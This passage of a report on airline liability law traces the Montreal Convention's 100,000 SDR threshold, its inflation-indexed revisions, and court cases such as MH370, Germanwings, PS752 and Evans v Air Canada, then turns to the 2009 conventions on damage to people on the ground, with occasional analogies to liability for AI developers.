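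The lower tier was modest by IATA's own figure. In 1996, 100,000 SDR was worth about $146,000, less than half of the $300,000 or more needed to match the $75,000 limit of 1966. Strict liability on American routes therefore covered less in real terms after the reform than it had thirty years earlier. The proposed 250,000 SDR would have slightly exceeded the old value. The comparison is not entirely fair to the reform, because $75,000 was also the most a passenger could normally receive.

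The European Union put the same two tiers into a regulation that took effect in October 1998 and covered every EU airline on domestic and international flights. So 100,000 SDR was already a threshold in European law and in the contracts of most of the world's international airlines before governments met to write a new treaty.

### The 1999 conference

ICAO's governing council began work on a new treaty in November 1995, about two weeks after the Kuala Lumpur meeting. Its legal committee met in 1997 with only 61 states present and could not agree on a rule for large claims. The committee left three versions of the second tier in the draft, with different burdens of proof, and introduced a possible third tier. In April 1998, a smaller group removed the alternatives and followed the IATA agreements and the European regulation.

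The draft split the conference that opened in Montreal on 10 May 1999. European and Latin American states supported it. Amana, who had access to the conference papers and is sympathetic to African countries' concerns, describes the main counter-proposals:

- **53 African states** wanted strict liability up to 100,000 SDR, presumed fault from there to 500,000 SDR, and a third tier above that in which the passenger would have to prove fault.
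- **16 Arab states** wanted the same three tiers, with the third starting at 400,000 SDR.
- **Vietnam** wanted passengers to prove negligence for everything above 100,000 SDR.

All of these proposals kept 100,000 SDR as the end of strict liability. The disagreement was about who should bear the loss above that sum if the evidence was inconclusive. For a passenger with a loss of 1,000,000 SDR, the results would have been as follows:

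| Rule | Evidence shows that the airline was careless | Nobody can explain the accident | The airline proves that it took care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty as adopted | 1,000,000 SDR | 1,000,000 SDR | 100,000 SDR |
| African proposal | 1,000,000 SDR | 500,000 SDR | 100,000 SDR |
| Arab proposal | 1,000,000 SDR | 400,000 SDR | 100,000 SDR |
| Vietnamese proposal | 1,000,000 SDR | 100,000 SDR | 100,000 SDR |

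The opponents, led by India, argued that presumed fault was "tantamount to strict liability". This is an exaggeration, because an airline that can prove it took care owes nothing above the threshold. But the claim is accurate for unexplained accidents, where the two rules produce the same result, and the proposals differed from the draft only in those cases.

Their economic argument was stronger. Developing countries said that unlimited liability might threaten the survival of small and medium-sized airlines, and that all airlines would pay higher insurance premiums while passengers from rich countries benefited most. Damages for a death depend heavily on lost earnings. The family of a low-paid worker may have a loss below 100,000 SDR, so it gains nothing from an unlimited upper tier, yet the worker's ticket helps pay for insurance that covers a banker in the next seat. The adopted rule does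 not address this objection. A third tier would have reduced the subsidy, but it would have harmed seriously injured passengers who could not find out what had happened.

Adopting a treaty required a two-thirds majority. Developing countries had more votes, but a treaty without the United States and Europe would have been of little use. The United States would accept only a text that let passengers sue in their home country, and other developed countries insisted on the terms of the IATA agreements or the EU regulation. On 17 May the president of the conference, the Jamaican lawyer Kenneth Rattray, sent the disputed points to an informal group of 27 delegates, which kept no minutes. On 25 May Rattray presented a "consensus package", and the delegates gave it a standing ovation. The conference adopted the treaty by consensus, and 52 states signed it on 28 May.

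Amana calls the outcome a product of "arm-twisting, bullying and deceit", because most delegates had waited outside while the group negotiated, but still urges states to ratify the convention. The complaint about procedure is hard to dismiss, but it concerns the upper tier and the choice of courts. There was little need to force through the 100,000 SDR threshold, because the opposing groups had already accepted it.

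The conference seems to have settled on 100,000 SDR because the IATA agreements already used that figure. Amana describes the agreements as the yardstick of what airlines, insurers and travellers would accept, and thinks the conference had no option but to recognise it. A higher figure would have increased the strict liability of the small airlines that were already worried about premiums, while a lower one would have taken away a right that most international passengers had under their tickets.

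The history of the 100,000 SDR figure explains it without any loss data, though such data may have come up in the group's private talks. Negotiators chose a round sum in 1971, others converted it into SDRs in 1975, and airlines adopted it in the 1990s. The only documented calculation of real value, IATA's adjustment of the $75,000 figure, pointed to a threshold at least twice as high. The 100,000 SDR threshold is therefore poor evidence of how much strict liability accident victims need or how much an industry can afford.

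### How Article 24 raises the threshold

The IATA agreements had no protection against inflation, and the history of the Warsaw Convention showed that inflation would erode the sum. Raising the old cap required a new treaty each time. IISTL's *The New Liability Limits of the Montreal Convention 1999 Take Effect* (2019) explains that this took a long time because states disagreed about what a human life was worth. Article 24 of the Montreal Convention lets states avoid that argument by having ICAO apply a formula they agreed on in advance.

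Every five years ICAO calculates how much consumer prices have risen since the last revision of the sums. It uses the countries whose currencies make up the SDR and weights them by their shares of the basket. ICAO's letter to governments of June 2024, which IATA passed on to its members, shows the working. For 2023, inflation was 4.1 per cent in the United States, 5.4 per cent in the euro area, 3.3 per cent in Japan, 7.3 per cent in the United Kingdom and 0.2 per cent in China. The dollar had a weight of 43 per cent, the euro 29, the yen 8, the pound 7 and the yuan 12. Multiplying each country's inflation by its weight and adding the results gives the average:

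1.76 + 1.57 + 0.26 + 0.51 + 0.02 ≈ 4.1 per cent

ICAO chained the yearly averages into an index, with 2018 prices set at 100. The index reached 105.7 in 2021, 113.2 in 2022 and 117.9 in 2023, so the inflation factor for the whole period was 17.9 per cent.

The sums change only if the inflation factor is more than 10 per cent. ICAO then notifies the member states of the new sums, which take effect six months later. States can stop the increase only if a majority of them register their disapproval within the first three months, in which case ICAO must refer the matter to a meeting of the parties. In 2024 ICAO sent the notice on 28 June, the deadline for objections was 30 September and the new sums applied from 28 December. ICAO counted 140 parties at the time, so a veto would have needed objections from about 70 governments. The EU is also a party but has no vote of its own in this procedure.

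A state that does nothing therefore counts as accepting the increase. Under the Warsaw Convention, an amendment bound a state only once that state ratified it, so a state that did nothing kept the old cap. The same formula applies to every sum in the table above, so the baggage and cargo limits rise with the threshold.

ICAO's *2019 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention of 1999* (2019) and its table for 2024 give the results so far:

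| Review | Inflation factor | Calculation | Threshold | Effective from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 13.1 per cent | 100,000 × 1.131 | 113,100 SDR | 30 December 2009 |
| 2014 | Below the 10 per cent trigger | No revision | 113,100 SDR | Unchanged |
| 2019 | 13.9 per cent | 113,100 × 1.139 | 128,821 SDR | 28 December 2019 |
| 2024 | 17.9 per cent | 128,821 × 1.179 | 151,880 SDR | 28 December 2024 |

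The formula counts inflation from the last revision, not the last review, so the 2019 increase also made up for the rise in prices before the 2014 review. But passengers injured before the increase did not benefit from it. By the end of the decade, the 113,100 SDR threshold had lost about 12 per cent of its purchasing power.

Article 24(3) allows a faster revision when inflation is severe. If prices have risen by more than 30 per cent since the last revision, one-third of the member states can ask for the same procedure to begin at once, and the five-year cycle then restarts. Even from 2018 to 2023, a period that included the steepest inflation since the treaty took effect, the inflation factor was well below 30 per cent. All four revisions and reviews so far have followed the ordinary timetable.

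### What the inflation formula leaves out

The most important gap in Article 24 is that it measures inflation only from 2003, when the Convention came into force. The 100,000 SDR figure dates from 1975, and its equivalent in gold francs from 1971, so the formula preserves a purchasing power that almost three decades of inflation had already reduced. In October 2024 IATA put the new threshold of 151,880 SDR at about $200,500. That is less than the $300,000 that IATA in 1993 considered equivalent to the 1966 sum, even before adjusting for inflation since then.

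A separate problem is that earnings tend to rise faster than prices over long periods, and lost earnings are often the largest part of a claim for death or serious injury. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year and earnings by 3.5 per cent, a threshold of 100,000 SDR that tracks prices exactly will reach about 164,000 SDR after 25 years. If a claim for lost earnings is worth 100,000 SDR at the start, a similar claim arising then will be worth about 236,000 SDR. The lower tier would have covered all of the first claim but will cover only 69 per cent of the later one.

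Court awards can also grow for reasons unrelated to prices or wages. Medical care becomes more elaborate and expensive, and judges or juries may put a higher value on pain or bereavement. A consumer price index reflects little of this. Linking the threshold to earnings would be an improvement, at least for the largest part of most serious claims, but it would also make the strict liability tier more expensive for airlines in the poorer countries that objected to the cost in 1999.

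The average inflation rate of the five economies in the SDR basket may not match the rate in any one of them. In 2022 prices rose by 9.1 per cent in the United Kingdom and 2.5 per cent in Japan. Most of the Convention's parties are outside the basket. Exchange rates correct some of the difference. If a country's currency loses value because of high inflation, a threshold in SDRs becomes larger in that currency. The correction is rough because exchange rates also move for other reasons.

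Finally, the adjustments lag behind prices. The 2024 revision used price data up to 2023, took effect at the end of 2024 and will normally apply for five years. A claimant in 2029 will therefore face a threshold based on prices from six years earlier. If inflation at a review is 9 or 10 per cent, the delay can be five years longer.

These flaws would be much more serious in a cap, because an outdated threshold reduces compensation only when the airline proves one of its defences. This advantage depends on the defences being hard to prove. If airlines could easily prove that they had taken care, the threshold would in practice become a cap again, and its exact level would matter to almost everyone with a serious injury.

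The most recent revision, according to IATA, was in December 2024. The next five-yearly review is due in 2029. If ICAO follows the same timetable as in 2024, any increase will apply from late December 2029. Until then the threshold will stay at 151,880 SDR, unless inflation passes 30 per cent and a third of the parties ask for an early revision.

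## MH370, Germanwings and a hard landing: the upper tier in court

To avoid paying more than the threshold, an airline has to convince a court that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. Reported judgments suggest this is hard. Airlines have had to pay more when nobody could explain the accident, and one airline lost even though three governments had approved its route and other airlines were using the same airport that morning. An airline does better if it can show there was no "accident" under Article 17, because the passenger then gets nothing from either tier.

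### MH370: an accident nobody can explain

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 vanished from radar on 8 March 2014 while flying from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. Searchers have never found the flight recorders. In January 2015 the Malaysian government declared the loss an accident and presumed that everyone had died.

The families of 75 passengers later brought 78 cases in Beijing. Cui (2025), in *Beijing court awards MH370 families compensation in landmark ruling*, reports that 47 were settled. The court decided eight more on 5 December 2025 and awarded over 2.9 million yuan, about $410,000, for each passenger. The money covers the death, funeral expenses, mental anguish and other losses. The other 23 cases were still open because the families had not completed the legal procedure for declaring their relatives dead.

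The court relied on the Montreal Convention and Chinese law, according to City News Service's *2.9m Yuan Each for 8 MH370 Victim Families* (2025). Press reports of the ruling do not mention Article 21, but the size of the awards shows that Malaysia Airlines either did not raise a defence under it or failed to prove one. Each family received about 300,000 SDR, while the threshold in March 2014 was 113,100 SDR. A court that accepted one of the airline's defences under Article 21 could not have awarded that much.

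It is easy to see why a defence would have failed. The Straits Times' *Flight MH370 families want ‘facts’ as China court hears appeal* (2026) lists the main theories about the disappearance. Each of them describes an unexpected event external to the passengers, so the families could satisfy Article 17 without choosing between them. The airline would have had to prove something different for each one:

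| Possible cause | What the airline must prove to pay only the threshold |
|---|---|
| A pilot crashed the aircraft deliberately | No defence is available, because the pilot was the airline's employee |
| Hijackers seized the aircraft | Its own security precautions were reasonable |
| A missile hit the aircraft | It had no good reason to avoid the route |
| A fire or technical fault disabled the aircraft | Careless maintenance, loading or flying did not contribute |

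In principle, an airline can win without knowing what happened if it can exclude every explanation that involves its own fault. Malaysia Airlines would have had to do that without the flight recorders, the main wreckage or a witness. Maintenance records might have helped rule out a technical fault, but not a deliberate act by a pilot. Because the airline had the burden of proof, it would have lost if the judge could not choose between the theories. A developer would face much the same difficulty if nobody could reconstruct why its AI model had failed.

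Two of the eight families appealed, and a Beijing court heard them on 28 July 2026. One father told reporters that the sum was so small because the first judge had treated the case like an ordinary local traffic accident. Jiang Hui, whose mother was on the flight, objected that the court had ruled only on compensation and had not established the facts. Under presumed fault, a court can order full compensation without finding out what went wrong. This is a real drawback for families who mainly want an explanation, though it suits those who mainly need money.

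News reports up to early December 2026 do not mention a decision on the appeal. The search for the wreckage resumed on 6 December, according to CGTN's *Search for missing MH370 plane resumes, families say* (2026). If it finds the flight recorders, they could affect the 23 open cases by enabling the airline to prove a defence or by confirming that its own crew was to blame.

### Germanwings: a deliberate crash by an employee

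On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, reported in 2016 that the co-pilot was mentally ill and had hidden this from his employer. He held a valid medical certificate, which aviation doctors had renewed each year although they knew he had suffered from depression. Private doctors treated him in the months before the crash, but none alerted the authorities or the airline.

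Even if Germanwings had followed every rule on the selection and medical supervision of pilots, it would have had no defence in the upper tier. An airline has to prove that the damage was not due to a wrongful act of its own "or its servants or agents", and the crash was the wrongful act of the co-pilot, who was a servant of the airline. Because he was its servant, the airline could not call him a third party either.

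Lawyers call this vicarious liability, where an employer is liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer was not at fault. The treaty's wording gives little support to an argument Germanwings might have made, that a pilot who murders his passengers is no longer doing his job. Article 30 protects employees only if they acted within the scope of their employment, but Article 21(2) has no such restriction.

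No reported judgment tested the point, because the dispute was mainly over how much the relatives should receive. Lufthansa, Germanwings' parent company, immediately paid €50,000 per passenger. It later offered €25,000 for each victim's suffering and €10,000 for each close relative, on top of compensation for financial losses.

Some relatives thought these sums were too low and sued Lufthansa and one of its flight schools in the German courts. They argued that the aviation doctors should have stopped the co-pilot from flying. The regional court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2020, and the higher regional court in Hamm upheld that decision in 2021. Both courts held that doctors who certify pilots as fit to fly perform a state task, so any claim over their mistakes had to be against the German state, not Lufthansa.

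The German rulings would not have helped the airline under Article 21. Even if a doctor had been careless and counted as a third party, the doctor's mistake would not have been the sole cause of the crash. The medical certificate might show that Germanwings was entitled to trust its co-pilot, but his act was still wrongful.

The crash of Air India flight 171 in Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025 may raise a similar issue. It killed 241 of the 242 people on board. India's accident investigators said in a preliminary report in July 2025 that the fuel switches for both engines had moved to the cut-off position seconds after take-off, and that the engines had then lost power. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. The report did not explain how the switches came to move.

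If a pilot moved the fuel switches deliberately or carelessly, Air India has no defence in the upper tier. If a manufacturing defect was the cause, the airline could limit its liability to 151,880 SDR per passenger, but only if it proved that its maintenance and crew were not at fault. If the cause remains uncertain, Air India will be in much the same position as Malaysia Airlines.

### Flight PS752: an approved route was not enough

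The most detailed ruling on the no-negligence defence concerns Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752. On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guard fired two missiles at the plane minutes after it left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. Families sued the airline in Ontario, in one class action and 101 individual cases.

The airline accepted that there had been an accident and that it was strictly liable for the lower tier. The only issue at trial was whether it could prove that it had not been negligent in letting the aircraft leave. If it succeeded, it would owe at most about C$235,000 per passenger.

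The airline had some good evidence. In *S. v. Ukraine International Airlines JSC* (2024), Justice Akbarali of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice accepted that the aircraft flying PS752 was airworthy, its crew were properly trained and the flight had kept to its approved path. Ukraine, Iran and Türkiye had all permitted the route. The aircraft was transmitting a signal that should have identified it as a civilian airliner. Earlier that night, Iran had begun firing ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American soldiers. Between the start of that attack and PS752's departure, 15 aircraft took off from the same airport and eight landed there.

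The airline had also reviewed the risk that morning. Its head of security, Petro Martynenko, had stayed on duty to monitor the situation. After learning of the missile attack, he decided that the danger had increased but was still acceptable. He assessed the risk alone, apparently because it was the morning after Orthodox Christmas and he did not want to disturb his colleagues.

Akbarali nevertheless found that the airline had failed to prove its case. The Court of Appeal for Ontario's *N.S. v. Ukraine International Airlines PJSC* (2025) sets out her main findings:

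- Martynenko had not obtained necessary information that was available, so his analysis of the risk was flawed.
- Nobody at the airline had carried out a safety assessment, which deals with unintentional hazards, to go with his security assessment, which deals with deliberate attacks.
- Martynenko had not contacted the flight's commander before departure.

A warning was available more than two and a half hours before PS752 took off. At about 3:37 a.m., the US Federal Aviation Administration banned American aircraft from Iranian airspace because a civilian flight might be misidentified. There is no evidence that PS752's crew knew about the missile attack.

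To decide whether the airline had been careless, the court compared it with a reasonable airline in similar circumstances. Lexology's *Aviation Liability* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, explains that Canadian judges consider custom, industry practice, professional standards and regulations. None is decisive on its own. Akbarali held that complying with Ukrainian law and the airline's own manuals would not have been enough, and that the airline also had to follow ICAO's guidance on flying over or near conflict zones.

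The most important document was an ICAO risk assessment manual, which is not legally binding. It lists five signs of a higher risk that someone will deliberately fire a missile at a civilian aircraft: military aircraft in combat, military transport flights, poorly trained missile crews, weak command and air traffic control, and routes close to strategic targets. The manual therefore set a higher standard than the binding rules of the airline's home country. But the airline's case was weaker than if it had fully complied with national rules, because Akbarali found that the airline's own manual had also required the missing safety assessment.

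According to Polyzogopoulos (2025) in *Court of Appeal Summaries*, whose own law firm acted for some of the families, the airline argued on appeal that other airlines had made the same decision, that the relevant governments had permitted the flight and that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in August 2025. The argument about other airlines has some force, because common practice is evidence of what is reasonable. But those airlines may have been careless too, and others had already rerouted to avoid Tehran's airspace because of the security risk.

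The airline also bore part of the burden of proof on causation. The families had to show that the missile strike killed the passengers, which nobody disputed, but not that a proper risk assessment would have kept the aircraft on the ground. The airline had to prove that its carelessness had made no difference, and it could not. This follows from Article 21(2), under which the airline must prove that the damage was not "due to" its negligence. A law that reversed the burden of proof only on whether the defendant had been careless would leave victims to prove that the carelessness had made a difference.

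The third-party defence also failed. The men who fired the missiles were far more to blame than a security manager who misjudged a risk, but the airline could not prove that they were solely to blame. It must therefore pay the full damages and try to recover the money from others.

This trial dealt only with liability, so another court will have to set those damages. Akbarali also ordered the airline to pay almost C$5 million towards the families' legal costs. An airline that contests the upper tier and loses can therefore owe substantial legal costs on top of damages.

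The findings suggest that the airline might have won with records showing that qualified staff had gathered the available warnings, assessed both kinds of risk against ICAO's guidance and told the commander what they knew. It could also have won by proving that a proper assessment would still have cleared the flight. General proof that it was a well-run airline with approved procedures was not enough, and its documents would have had to concern that particular departure.

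### When compliance means that there was no accident

In all these cases something had plainly gone wrong, and the airline's care affected only its upper-tier liability. Compliance can help an airline much more when the event was arguably normal.

The US Supreme Court set out the usual definition of "accident", an unexpected or unusual event external to the passenger, in *Air France v Saks* (1985), a case under the older Warsaw Convention. A passenger had gone deaf in one ear as her aircraft descended towards Los Angeles, but the cabin pressure system had worked normally. The court held that her body's reaction to an ordinary descent was not an accident, however unexpected it was.

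Canadian courts use the same definition under the Montreal Convention, as Lexology notes. An accident can also be a failure to act. In *Olympic Airways v Husain* (2004), an asthmatic passenger died after a flight attendant repeatedly refused to move him away from the smoking section. The US Supreme Court treated the refusal as part of an accident.

The EU Court of Justice uses a slightly different definition. In a 2019 case against the Austrian airline Niki, a cup of hot coffee tipped over and scalded a young girl. Nobody could establish whether a faulty folding table or the aircraft's vibration had caused the spill. The court described an accident as an unforeseen, harmful and involuntary event, and held that it need not involve a risk typical of flying, so the girl did not have to explain why the cup had moved.

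Two years later the same court decided *YL v Altenrhein Luftfahrt*, the hard landing case. In March 2014 a passenger flew from Vienna to St Gallen-Altenrhein, a small Swiss airport near the Alps. She said the landing had given her a slipped disc and claimed about €69,000. The flight recorder showed a vertical load of 1.8 g, or 1.8 times normal gravity, which was within the 2 g limit for the aircraft's landing gear and structure. The Austrian courts found no pilot error, and a firm landing at that airport was safer than a very soft one.

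The Austrian Supreme Court referred the case to the EU court for an interpretation of the treaty. The EU court held that a landing is not an accident if it stays within the aircraft's operating procedures and limits, taking account of good practice among pilots, even if the passenger experiences it as unforeseen. This interpretation defeated the passenger's claim.

The passenger's entire claim was below the threshold, so Altenrhein could not have reduced it by proving care under Article 21(2). But the landing was within the aircraft's operating limits and therefore not an accident, so she could not recover under the lower tier.

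A good argument supports this result. Every flight involves some jolts and pressure changes, and a few passengers will have weak backs or sensitive ears. If any harmful landing counted as an accident, the airline would in effect insure its passengers' health. The word "accident" has to exclude something, and courts can use flight recorder data to check whether a landing stayed within the aircraft's operating limits.

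The drawback is that the part of the rule that is supposed to be strict now includes a question about the airline's conduct. The burden of proof also shifts to the passenger, who has to show that there was an accident. The rule also creates a sharp boundary. If the recorder had shown 2.1 g, the landing would probably have counted as an accident, and the airline would have been strictly liable for the same slipped disc. The people who set the operating limits therefore help decide which passengers are compensated, although that is not why they set them.

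Compliance with technical limits decided the Altenrhein case, but approvals and manuals did not save Ukraine International Airlines. The outcomes differed because the courts were answering different questions. In the Altenrhein case, the limits were evidence that the landing had been normal. A missile strike is clearly not normal, so the Ontario court had to decide whether a reasonable airline would have let the flight leave.

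### Evans v Air Canada: a ticket notice did not waive the defence

Renae Evans and another passenger said that severe turbulence on an Air Canada flight from Vancouver to Sydney in July 2019 had caused them spinal and psychological injuries. Air Canada argued that it had not been negligent and that each could therefore recover no more than 113,100 SDR, or about A$240,000.

The passengers tried to avoid a dispute about negligence by relying on Article 25, which allows an airline to promise its passengers more than the treaty requires. They pointed to a sentence in Air Canada's terms: "There are no financial limits in respect of death or bodily injury." They argued that the airline had thereby given up its defence and was strictly liable for all their losses.

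The judge at first instance agreed with the passengers in 2023, but an appeal court reversed that decision. In *Evans v Air Canada* (2025), five judges of the High Court of Australia unanimously dismissed the passengers' appeal. They agreed that Article 25 would have allowed Air Canada to give up the defence, but held that it had not done so. The sentence the passengers relied on merely described the treaty, which sets no overall limit on liability for death or injury.

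The rest of Air Canada's terms supported this reading. Canadian regulations required the airline to tell passengers about the limits of its liability, and the neighbouring clauses set out those limits for baggage, delay and the older Warsaw rules. Air Canada had expressly waived certain defences under the Warsaw Convention, but used no such language here. Its terms also incorporated the Montreal Convention's liability rules, and another clause denied liability for injuries that the airline's negligence had not caused.

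The decision seems right on the wording, but the passengers were understandably misled. The notice is true, but it leaves out the defence that may matter most to someone with a serious injury. If the High Court had ruled the other way, other airlines whose terms contain the same standard sentence could have faced unlimited strict liability.

The appeal did not settle how much Evans and the other passenger should receive, or whether Air Canada had been careful. But in a turbulence case, an airline might have a realistic chance of proving that it was careful. The evidence would probably include weather forecasts, reports from other aircraft, radar data and the times at which the crew switched on the seat-belt signs. If this evidence showed that the turbulence was undetectable and that the crew had reacted properly, the airline would have a much stronger case than Malaysia Airlines or Ukraine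 International Airlines.

### How often airlines use the defence

There seems to be no public count of how often airlines contest the upper tier or how often they succeed. It is also hard to find a clear reported case in which an airline proved it was not negligent and so paid only the threshold. British Airways failed in the Heathrow case, where a passenger slipped on spilt liqueur, and Ukraine International Airlines failed in Ontario. Air Canada's defence had not been decided on the facts when its case reached the High Court.

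Full trials on the question appear to be rare. The Montreal Convention has been in force in Canada since 2003, but Lexology's Canadian chapter cites only the PS752 case on how courts apply the no-negligence defence. Mondaq's *Airline held liable in landmark case involving conflict zone*, a law firm's note on the 18-day trial, calls it "first-of-its-kind". That label is weak evidence because law firms like to present cases as landmarks, and it may refer to the conflict zone rather than the defence.

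Many claims never reach the upper tier. When the delegates in Montreal settled on two tiers in 1999, the conference chairman said the threshold would apply in most cases. If a passenger breaks a wrist, the airline has no reason to prove it was careful, because it owes the full loss anyway.

Airlines may also choose not to use the defence when they could. The High Court of Australia quoted Bin Cheng, a professor of air law, who observed in 2004 that major airlines increasingly ignored the limits in serious cases and paid full damages. Cheng thought that insuring passengers for full compensation cost hardly more than insuring them for 100,000 SDR each, given the price of modern aircraft and of running an international airline. The judges cited this when they rejected Air Canada's argument that giving up the defence would make no commercial sense.

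Cheng's observation is more than twenty years old and relied on statements from people in the industry, not on a survey of claims. Air Canada's conduct also suggests caution, since it fought through three levels of court to keep the defence. Ukraine International Airlines went through a long trial and an appeal. At least some airlines still think the defence is worth a lot of money.

Settlements limit what can be learned from judgments. Of the 78 MH370 cases in Beijing, 60 per cent ended in agreements, and the published figures for the eight judgments do not show what the other families accepted. An airline with a hopeless defence has good reason to settle early, especially if it may have to pay the passenger's legal costs. A passenger who expects the airline to prove that it was not negligent may settle for little more than the threshold. Neither settlement produces a judgment, so published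 decisions are not a fair sample of all disputes.

The defence can affect these settlements even if no airline ever wins a trial with it. Take the surgeon whose hand was crushed by a falling case and who lost 1,000,000 SDR. If both sides think that the airline has a 20 per cent chance of proving its care, her claim is worth about 830,000 SDR before legal costs:

0.8 × 1,000,000 + 0.2 × 151,880 = 830,376

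If the airline's chance is 70 per cent, the same calculation gives about 406,000 SDR. Settling near that figure would save the airline almost 600,000 SDR, and no judge would examine its maintenance records. Under ordinary negligence law, a passenger with a 30 per cent chance of winning would have a claim worth only 300,000 SDR, and her chance would probably be lower because she would bear the burden of proof.

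## The 2009 conventions: compensation for people on the ground

Most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no contract with the defendant. Their nearest equivalent in aviation is a person whose house is hit by a crashing aircraft, and the Montreal Convention gives that person no claim.

In May 2009 governments agreed on two more treaties, to compensate people on the ground. One covers ordinary accidents and keeps a version of Article 21's two tiers. The other covers hijacking and terrorism, and replaces the upper tier with an international fund and a much narrower form of liability. Neither treaty is in force, but both are still relevant to AI liability because the negotiators had to adapt the airline rule to victims who were strangers to the airline and whose number nobody could predict.

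### How one draft became two treaties

The Rome Convention of 1952 already covered people on the ground. It makes the aircraft's operator, normally the airline, liable regardless of fault for damage on the surface in another member state, but limits the amount it must pay, as LegaCarta's *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties* explains. It has always had less support than the passenger treaties. ICAO's *Promotion of the Ratification of International Air Law Instruments* (2024), a paper for the agency's legal committee, lists 51 parties to the Rome Convention and 152 to the Warsaw Convention.

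The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the gap urgent. Insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, and airlines needed government-backed insurance to resume flying. ICAO's council set up a special group on the problem, according to the book chapter *The Insurability of Aviation War and Terrorism Risks*.

An early draft of a new treaty extended the airline rule to damage on the ground. Wastnage reported in the trade magazine Flight International that the draft applied presumed fault to crash damage and used the passenger figure of 100,000 SDR per person, except after unlawful interference. Wastnage calls the figure a cap, but combined with presumed fault it may have worked as a threshold. ICAO said the draft would give victims' families uniform compensation and keep lawsuits out of countries with unusually high awards, such as the United States.

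Sean Gates, a legal adviser to the International Union of Aviation Insurers, objected that this draft would presume an airline negligent if terrorists again used its aircraft as a weapon. Gates called this "particularly unfair and unreasonable" because lax airport security might be just as much to blame. The objection is strong for terrorism but much weaker for an ordinary crash, where the airline usually knows more than anyone else about what went wrong.

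The final texts treat the two situations separately. According to Mondaq's *Conventions on third party damage move a step closer*, 81 states attended the Montreal conference that completed the texts after almost a decade of discussions.

### The General Risks Convention: one threshold for the whole crash

The treaty on ordinary accidents is the *Convention on Compensation for Damage Caused by Aircraft to Third Parties* (2009), known as the General Risks Convention. Claimants have to prove only that an aircraft in flight directly caused their damage. They don't need to show an "accident", so a dispute like the one over the hard landing at Altenrhein could not arise. But nobody has a claim for damage caused by the mere passage of an aircraft that obeys the traffic rules, for example if a farmer's cattle bolt when a jet flies over at a permitted height.

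The operator is strictly liable up to a sum that depends on the aircraft's maximum take-off weight. Both 2009 treaties use the same scale:

| Maximum take-off weight | Sum per event, in SDR | In dollars, about |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 kg | 750,000 | $1 million |
| Over 500 kg, up to 1,000 kg | 1.5 million | $2 million |
| Over 1,000 kg, up to 2,700 kg | 3 million | $4 million |
| Over 2,700 kg, up to 6,000 kg | 7 million | $9.4 million |
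| Over 6,000 kg, up to 12,000 kg | 18 million | $24 million |
| Over 12,000 kg, up to 25,000 kg | 80 million | $107 million |
| Over 25,000 kg, up to 50,000 kg | 150 million | $201 million |
| Over 50,000 kg, up to 200,000 kg | 300 million | $401 million |
| Over 200,000 kg, up to 500,000 kg | 500 million | $668 million |
| Over 500,000 kg | 700 million | $936 million |

Suppose an 80-tonne airliner, such as a Boeing 737, hits a block of flats and causes losses of 500 million SDR. The operator is strictly liable for the first 300 million. Under Article 4(3), its liability is capped there only if it proves that it was not negligent or that another person was solely at fault. Otherwise it owes the full 500 million. The 300 million is therefore a threshold, like the one in Article 21 of the Montreal Convention, except that it applies per event rather than per passenger. ICAO's *Administrative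 Package for Ratification of or Accession to the General Risks Convention*, a guide for governments that want to join, describes the operator's liability as "both strict and fault-based".

The Montreal Convention sets a threshold for each passenger, while the General Risks Convention sets one for the whole crash, which all the victims share. The next table shows how this affects what each victim would be sure to receive if the same airliner crashed, each victim had lost 1,000,000 SDR and the operator proved that it took care. For comparison, the last column applies Montreal's current threshold to people on the ground.

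| Victims on the ground | Each victim's share of 300 million SDR | With a threshold of 151,880 SDR per person |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000,000 SDR | 151,880 SDR |
| 200 | 1,000,000 SDR | 151,880 SDR |
| 2,000 | 150,000 SDR | 151,880 SDR |
| 10,000 | 30,000 SDR | 151,880 SDR |

The shared sum gives each victim more than a per-person threshold would until there are about 1,975 victims, and each share keeps shrinking as the number rises. In almost any realistic crash, then, people on the ground would have a much better guarantee than the passengers. A sum per event also suits insurers, because an airline knows how many passengers it carries but not how many people on the ground a crash would harm. With a per-person threshold, a careful operator would owe 1.52 billion SDR to 10,000 victims, a figure nobody could have calculated before take-off.

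The drawback of this certainty is that the guarantee is worth least in the largest disasters, which would be a more serious flaw for AI than for aviation.

If the available money falls short, claims for death and injury are paid before claims for property damage under Article 5. If a careful operator's 300 million SDR had to cover 400 million in claims for death and injury and 200 million for wrecked buildings, injured people and bereaved families would receive 75 per cent of their losses, and the owners of the buildings would receive nothing.

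In some respects the treaty covers more kinds of harm than the Montreal Convention. A resident could claim for a recognised psychiatric illness caused by direct exposure to likely death or injury, even without a physical wound. A passenger with the same illness after the same crash might have no claim, because the Montreal Convention requires "bodily injury". The treaty also covers environmental damage if the law of the affected country allows compensation for it.

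The General Risks Convention makes one large exception to the operator's liability, for damage that is the direct consequence of armed conflict or civil disturbance. Ukraine International Airlines had to compensate its passengers' families in full even though missiles had destroyed the aircraft. If wreckage from such a flight killed people on the ground and a court treated their deaths as a direct consequence of armed conflict, the airline would owe their families nothing under the convention.

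### The Unlawful Interference Convention: a cap and a fund

The treaty on hijacking and terrorism is ICAO's *Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties* (2009), which lawyers call the Unlawful Interference Convention. It also makes the operator strictly liable, with a limit set by the same scale of aircraft weights. But the operator doesn't have to prove it was careful for the limit to apply, and a victim cannot go above the limit by showing negligence. Most of the compensation for a large attack would come from a new body, the International Civil Aviation Compensation Fund.

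If terrorists flew the 80-tonne airliner into a city centre, the payments would come in three layers:

| Part of the total loss | Who pays | What the claimants must prove |
|---|---|---|
| The first 300 million SDR | The operator | The attack and the damage |
| The next 3 billion SDR | The fund | The attack and the damage |
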